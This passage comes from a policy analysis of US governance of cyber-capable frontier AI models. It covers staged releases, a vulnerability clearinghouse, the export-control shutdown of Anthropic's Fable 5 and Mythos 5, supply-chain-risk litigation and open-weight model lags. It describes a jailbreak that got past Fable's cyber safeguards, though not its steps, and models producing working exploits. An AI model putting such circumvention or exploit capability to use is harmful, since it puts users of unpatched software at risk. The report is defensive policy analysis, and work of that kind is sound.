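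| Government's part | Consulted on the expansion | Requested the limit and reportedly approved each partner | No role in choosing testers described in OpenAI's announcements |
| Outcome | No public release; partners moved to Mythos 5 | Public release on July 9 | Wide release, with advanced cyber functions restricted |

Astra's approach lets a developer earn money from a model while defenders use its most dangerous abilities. But those abilities are still in the public version, so the defenders' head start lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak, attackers everywhere can use it immediately. Glasswing is safer in this respect because outsiders have no account to attack from, but they also get none of the model's ordinary benefits.

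### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Partners that search the same popular software will often find the same flaws, and its maintainers may then have to read dozens of reports about one bug. The Treasury-led clearinghouse, which the White House announced on July 14 as Gold Eagle, is meant partly to prevent this.

Companies that join the clearinghouse can submit flaws they found with AI. The clearinghouse checks whether each flaw is real and removes duplicates. A senior White House official said engineers from industry and government would then decide which flaws were most urgent and work on fixing them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House would not name the companies involved.

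Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to the makers of the affected software through VINCE, an existing platform CISA uses for such reports. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the usual goal is for the agency, the maker and the person who found the flaw to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions. By industry convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A partner that reported a flaw on its first day with a new model might therefore still be waiting for a patch when a 30-day head start ended.

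SC Media, reporting on the launch, noted that the clearinghouse can't order anyone to fix flaws. The administration also hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. Luta Security, which advises on handling flaw reports, warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a convenient target. It argued that the real bottleneck was fixing flaws, and recommended paying open-source maintainers and considering liability laws for commercial software. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but accepted that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

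That more modest benefit could still be valuable. Anthropic's figures suggest that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Removing duplicates and false alarms would free some of their time, though it would not give them more people.

At a hearing on June 3, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that Trump's AI order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

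### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US procedure for deciding whether officials who learn of a software flaw should tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret so that intelligence agencies can use it to break into foreign computers and spy on their users. Disclosure protects everyone who uses the software, including Americans.

Until 2010, agencies had no shared process for weighing these interests, and the NSA's director made the decision, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) In 2015 the White House released heavily redacted guidelines after a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Intercept (2016) reported that former officials found the rules vague. The White House published a fuller charter in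 2017.

The case for keeping software flaws secret, as Fortune (2016) summarised it, is that strong encryption leaves intelligence and law enforcement agencies few other ways to reach their targets. Critics reply that other people can find or steal the same flaws. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, pointed to a leaked attack on Cisco firewalls that used a flaw the company could have fixed years earlier. In 2017, the WannaCry attack used an NSA exploit and disrupted British hospitals, according to The Century Foundation.

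AI strengthens the critics' argument. A secret flaw is most valuable while nobody else can find it, but rivals could find it within months if several companies soon have models as good as Mythos Preview. Suppose officials kept 40 of the 1,000 flaws in the example secret. After 90 days, 160 flaws would still be open to attackers instead of 125. The extra 35 would probably include some of the most useful, because an intelligence agency would want to keep those.

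Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the equities process or settle what happens to a flaw that the NSA discovers by using a developer's unreleased model. The framework's conditions on government use could require disclosure, but they haven't been published.

The same uncertainty could discourage companies from using Gold Eagle. A company that suspects the NSA might keep its report secret has a reason to contact the software's maker directly instead of the clearinghouse. The government could address this by promising to tell the maker about every confirmed flaw that a company submits, while applying the equities process to flaws that its own staff find.

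### Government influence over the list

Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for covered frontier models. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for selecting partners, and Latham & Watkins points out that it doesn't define "other trusted partners." A company that officials left out would have no published standard to appeal to.

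Early access is valuable to companies. A bank could use it to repair its systems before its competitors do, and a security firm could use it to build a better product. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the possibility of favouritism in its headline. Tom's Hardware observed that the agencies reviewing a model would also help choose its partners, so a developer wanting a quick review would have a reason to accept their suggestions. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

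Partners could also face pressure. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warned that the government may ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with it. A company might agree to more than it wants to for fear of losing its place on the next list.

The administration's main reply is that the process is voluntary. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the word "collaborate" leaves the developer a say. Involving officials also has a practical benefit, since they may know from classified intelligence which pipelines or hospitals foreign hackers are targeting. A list that a company draws up alone can be unfair as well, since it may favour the company's best customers.

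These are good reasons to let the government advise on partners, but they don't explain why there are no published criteria. The preview of GPT-5.6 also weakens the claim that developers are free to refuse, because OpenAI accepted a process it openly disliked. No published account of that preview shows that officials rejected a company for political reasons. But OpenAI didn't name the partners, so outsiders couldn't have spotted a pattern. Officials could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry without telling attackers which organisations have the model.

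Small institutions could lose out even if the selection is fair. Anthropic chose partners whose failure could affect 100 million people, which makes sense for finding flaws in shared software, but no rural hospital would qualify. CISA's task of getting defensive tools to small institutions is separate from the selection of early partners, and the order sets no deadline for giving these institutions a model.

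Supporters of staged release can answer that small institutions benefit without using the model themselves. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that runs Windows gets the patch too. But the hospital still has to install it, and the patch doesn't help with old equipment that no longer receives updates or with mistakes in how the hospital set up its network.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources, starting with the United States. Its priorities include water systems, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks. OpenAI sets the price of the access it subsidises, so the programme may cost it much less than $1 billion. It also intends recipients to use the subsidised access within six months, but a small utility will always need someone to find and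 repair flaws.

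## Restricting a model that is already out

If officials discover a danger in a model after it is public, they need its developer to repair, restrict or withdraw it. The US government has forced a withdrawal once. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The June 2026 shutdown, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

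Within three days, officials knew that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials about it, including Treasury Secretary Bessent. Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then took part in White House meetings on Friday, June 12, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

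At 5:21 p.m. Eastern that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not bar American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

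Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. This was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, but Anthropic had no time to apply.

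More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. According to sources in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the negotiations, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

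On June 26, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters put the number of organisations at more than 100, according to The State of AI, a news site. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

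Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days before it was shut down, returned worldwide on July 1 after about two and a half weeks offline. Government influence over Mythos 5 outlasted the legal controls, since Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials to widen access among Glasswing partners. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

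### How one letter created a licence requirement

American export controls cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company may need a licence because its product is on a control list, or because of who will use it and for what purpose.

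Model weights are not on the list. A Biden-era rule would have added them, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement binds the company at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

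The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, even if the engineer never leaves California. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither clearly applies. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter covered foreign nationals from every country, and he didn't identify a military-intelligence use. The Washington Examiner relayed a report that the order was partly a response to suspected Chinese access. That would fit the provision better, but it wouldn't explain why a bank in London also had to lose access.

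The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four House members asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

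People who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything to them. That depends partly on what the government is trying to control.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". But a control on the weights wouldn't affect ordinary users. It would affect Anthropic employees who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

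The government could also try to control a model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some AI outputs. Just Security, a law and policy site, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The argument is strong for an answer like that, but it doesn't cover answers unrelated to controlled items, such as a menu translation. Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled outputs.

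Lutnick controlled all access to the running model, which is the hardest approach to defend. Harvard Law Review's essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a "release" because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If using Fable isn't a release, the department had no authority to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using it.

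The essay also compares Fable with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreign national in the United States object code doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. A Fable user receives even less, because the program never leaves Anthropic's servers.

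Rozenshtein points to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. He argues that the House thought this was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to software run on American servers.

The government's best reply is that distillation can turn access to a model into a transfer of technology, as Anthropic's own complaints about its rivals suggest. But this argument justifies limiting bulk use by suspected competitors much better than it justifies cutting off a person who asks ten questions a day.

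In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary, Loveless sets out a broader case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This reasonably explains why the government would want the power, but it does less to show that Congress granted it.

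Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this plausible, but the exception is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated it.

A user, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that access isn't a release. The controls ended a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question. Another administration could therefore send a similar letter while the law is still as unclear as it was in June.

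### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused.

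Anthropic described the same finding as narrow. On June 12 it said it had seen the technique used to identify a few minor vulnerabilities. It said these were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On June 30 it gave more detail, including that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It hadn't mentioned this code in its first statement.

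Anthropic then gave other models the same work and reported that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If this is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new and added almost no risk.

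However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for. Fable is built on a model that is much better at hacking than Haiku. A method that gets Fable to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that Haiku would miss, and a test on easy flaws wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't publish tests on harder targets.

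There is little independent evidence. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the report and told the Washington Examiner that the output could help find vulnerabilities and produce test scripts that someone could turn into proof-of-concept code. Her account is closer to Anthropic's description than to Sacks's, because an attacker would still need to do more work to get a usable weapon. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials. The House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and for the results of any tests on other companies' models.

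Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that recalling a commercial model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. This is probably true, given UK AISI's record of getting past safeguards. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected jailbreaks. It relied on several layers of protection, including keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The US government and others had tested the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

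The government could still accept some jailbreaks but not this one. The same weakness matters more in a more capable model, so officials could reasonably be stricter with Fable than with an older model. But they never published a standard that set stricter rules for more capable models, and they reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities.

The lack of a standard encouraged suspicion that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The company was in court with the Pentagon at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. But by June 26 the administration had also persuaded OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about cyber abilities in general and not only about Anthropic.

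### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests to Fable go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user is notified. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

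Neither side's account explains very well why the controls ended. If the jailbreak revealed only what other models already offered, the new filter made little difference to public safety. If the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon, a filter trained against one technique seems a weak reason to put the model back on sale, because someone could find another technique.

The promises Anthropic made to the government may explain more. It said it would:

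- give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers;
- report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

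Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions. But Lutnick's letter of June 26 suggests a connection, because he cited a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He didn't elaborate, so it is unclear whether the company gave officials any say over when it releases future models.

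Anthropic also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. The company hasn't published scores for the others.

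A shared scale would let both sides argue about a score instead of descriptive terms. But the companies drafting this one sell AI models or invest in them, and the published outline doesn't give the score at which a government should act, so officials would have to set it themselves.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government had already put pressure on Anthropic as a customer. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As a customer, an agency can refuse to sign a contract or buy from someone else. When the negotiations broke down, Hegseth went further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the government to stop its contractors from using the company's products as well.

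He acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations separately. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in the case over the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She issued a permanent injunction against that designation.

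The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training the model, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

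The case depended partly on how the court read a list in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last item, like the others, requires bad intent, but the majority held that it doesn't. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. That reasoning would apply to almost any software supplier.

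Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term he considered essential. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the government's explanation had come after the decision. They noted that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination on March 3, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn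 Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the FASCSA designation remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors. Some contractors may have to report where they use Claude on government work and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to.

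The two disputes create awkward incentives for developers. In March the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting its model too strongly, and in June the Commerce Department penalised it for safeguards that were too weak. The restrictions were of different kinds, but a company could conclude from both cases that its relations with officials matter more than how good its safeguards are.

### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

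The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so in that respect IEEPA fits model access better than export law does. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include an AI's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is a poor substitute because it was designed for imports from adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this route as even shakier than the one Lutnick took.

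The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining something from a company than to taking its product off the market. The president can use it to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and to direct how industry allocates materials and services. The president can also use it to collect information, as President Biden did with his 2023 order. An official could plausibly use it to get testers computing time on a developer's servers. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would stretch the power to allocate services much further.

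| Power | Authority | Speed | Reach | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Hours | Users abroad and foreign nationals in the US; everyone, if the developer can't separate them | Licence application or talks with Commerce; a lawsuit on limited grounds |
| Procurement terms | Agencies' power to choose what they buy | Usually weeks or months | Government use and work done under contract | Contract claims, bid protests or a lawsuit |
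| Supply-chain-risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 or FASCSA | Days, if officials claim urgency | Government systems and contractors' work for the government | District court for the first law, the D.C. Circuit for FASCSA |
| Emergency economic powers | IEEPA | Potentially days, once the president declares an emergency | Transactions with a foreign interest, except informational materials | Treasury licence or a lawsuit |
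| Defense Production Act | The act and presidential orders under it | Potentially days for an order, longer for a reporting rule | Companies in the US, mainly to obtain supplies, services or information | A lawsuit |

Only the export letter has removed a model from the public market, and it is hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to contest agency decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, but that takes time, and a new model loses value every week it is offline. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and noted that the White House had chosen voluntary review only ten days earlier.

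### What an orderly restriction would need

Anthropic does not object to the power itself, and said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had written that such a decision should follow a third-party assessment. A better procedure would not make officials wait while people were in danger, but it would require them to put some things in writing before they acted.

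Most importantly, officials should issue a finding that states which ability worries them, what evidence they have and whether people can already get the same ability from other models. The former officials who criticised the Pentagon's designation described a similar process, in which an agency identifies a specific threat, assesses the consequences, considers alternatives and records its reasons before it acts. The developer needs enough of the evidence to reproduce the problem, and Anthropic said it didn't have enough at first. Officials can share classified details with a few of the developer's cleared employees and publish a summary.

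A finding also makes it possible to set a sensible scope for a restriction. The jailbreak defeated Fable's safeguards, so it revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which vetted partners had received with fewer safeguards from the start. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 anyway, and the defenders using it lost access for two weeks. He could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to an older model and keep Fable running for everything else. If the filters that identify such requests were unreliable, this would have been a poor solution, and a full withdrawal would have been easier to justify.

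Nationality was a poor way to divide users, because under the order an American criminal could keep access but a British hospital could not. Anthropic's customers, many of whom connect their own software to its models, would also have had difficulty enforcing the order. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised in the National Law Review that a company could breach the controls if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to Fable. A limit based on what users do, or on whether Anthropic has verified them, would target the danger more directly.

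Users who depend on a model need notice before it is restricted. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, complained that users had "no warning or transition period". Some companies' software switches automatically to the newest model, so they may have been relying on Fable without choosing to. Advance notice also gives attackers more time to use the model. For a narrow jailbreak that few people know about, two or three days' notice would probably do little harm. If attackers were already using a universal jailbreak, the developer should cut access immediately and warn customers at the same time. Developers could reduce the disruption in either case by testing in advance whether customers' software still works with an older model.

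Finally, the developer needs to know how the restriction can end. The House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it. In his June 26 letter, as quoted by Axios, Lutnick answered only the last question, keeping the decision for himself. A better order would name the tests a repaired model must pass and who will run them, and would let access return in stages. It would also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials justified renewing it with current evidence.

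## Open-weight and foreign models

Lutnick could get Fable 5 taken offline in one evening because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people would have had three days to download them before his letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have deleted their copies.

### A release that can't be taken back

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights as persistent and irreversible. In the earlier invented example, a model adds two successful attacks a year. If the model is closed and its developer notices the misuse and stops it after three months, the release adds half an attack on average. Nobody can cut off misuse of an open-weight model this way, so it keeps adding attacks until defences improve or attackers move to something better.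 Users can also make the model more dangerous by training it further or building better software around it. Officials therefore have to judge an open model by what it could do without safeguards and with improvements that nobody has made yet.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are Chinese open-weight models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro is much worse at hacking.

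*Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more worrying example. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so defenders need to get it to users quickly.

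### The security case for open weights

Supporters argue that open weights let outsiders check a model. Researchers can study its internals without the developer's permission, and AISI uses open models for some of its own safety research. This scrutiny is incomplete because developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and training code private.

Open weights also make defenders less dependent on a supplier. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same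 article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The episode shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that a closed one would have done worse.

The third argument is that if American companies published better open models, allies could build on those instead of Chinese ones. Countries without a leading developer often build on someone else's open model, and increasingly that model is Chinese. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model at its launch and received government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

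American companies would have some catching up to do. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, five points below a Qwen model that Alibaba published 11 days earlier, though the margins of error overlap. To win over allies, an American open model needs to match only the best Chinese open model, not the best closed model. Publishing a model at that level would add little risk, since attackers can already download an equally capable one, but the same argument wouldn't justify publishing the weights of Mythos 5.

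### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data, which is a generous test. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

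Epoch warned that even this could understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

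For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The four-to-seven-month estimate slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, since V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a Claude model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also compared GLM-5.2 with older American models.

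| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, best open model each day | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2: 4 months; V4-Pro: 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2: almost 7 months; V4-Pro: more than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General and cyber, GLM-5.2 | General: 6 months; cyber: 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

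Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite, so a planner should probably assume a lag of about four to seven months.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, a warning that matters most for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. None of these estimates shows how far open models lag in helping someone make a biological weapon.

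AISI also said it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has partly matched them. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. But it completed only 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

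### Two delays against a four-month lag

A delay keeps a new ability away from attackers only until they can get it from a model that nobody controls:

useful delay = the shorter of the planned delay and the open-model lag

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model and gives it to defenders on day 0, and an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 120. As in the earlier repair example, defenders start with 1,000 flaws and fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days.

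| | No delay | 30-day delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model becomes public | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
| Equal open-weight model appears | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Flaws open when attackers get the ability, if the closed model's safeguards fail on release | 1,000 | 500 | 63 |
| The same, if those safeguards hold | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The 30-day delay is much shorter than the lag. It halves the number of open flaws if the safeguards fail immediately, but doesn't change that number if they hold. The delay therefore protects against bad safeguards, and a developer with good ones gains less from it.

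Only the first 120 days of the six-month delay are useful. During the last 60, an attacker can download an equally capable open-weight model while the developer's ordinary customers still can't use the closed one. With a seven-month lag, all six months would be useful, and only 16 flaws would still be open when the closed model became public. The case for a long delay therefore depends heavily on the estimated lag, which is uncertain by several months.

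The calculation also assumes that the delay doesn't slow down open developers. If they rely on distilling the closed model once it is public, a six-month delay could set their version back by up to six months. Anthropic's claim that it saw no attempts to distil the models it withheld from the public is consistent with this. But open developers also make progress on their own, so the setback is probably somewhere between zero and the full length of the delay.

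### Testing foreign models after release

The US government can't require a Chinese company to submit a model for review, but anyone can test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own cloud servers. This kept CAISI's private test questions from Z.ai, but it also meant CAISI learned nothing about the service Z.ai runs for customers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

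The results varied widely by subject. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the American models in mathematics. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a well-known public software test, it scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%, but on a private test that CAISI had built, the scores were 42% and 61%. The wider gap on the private test gives some support to the view that public tests understate how far open models trail.

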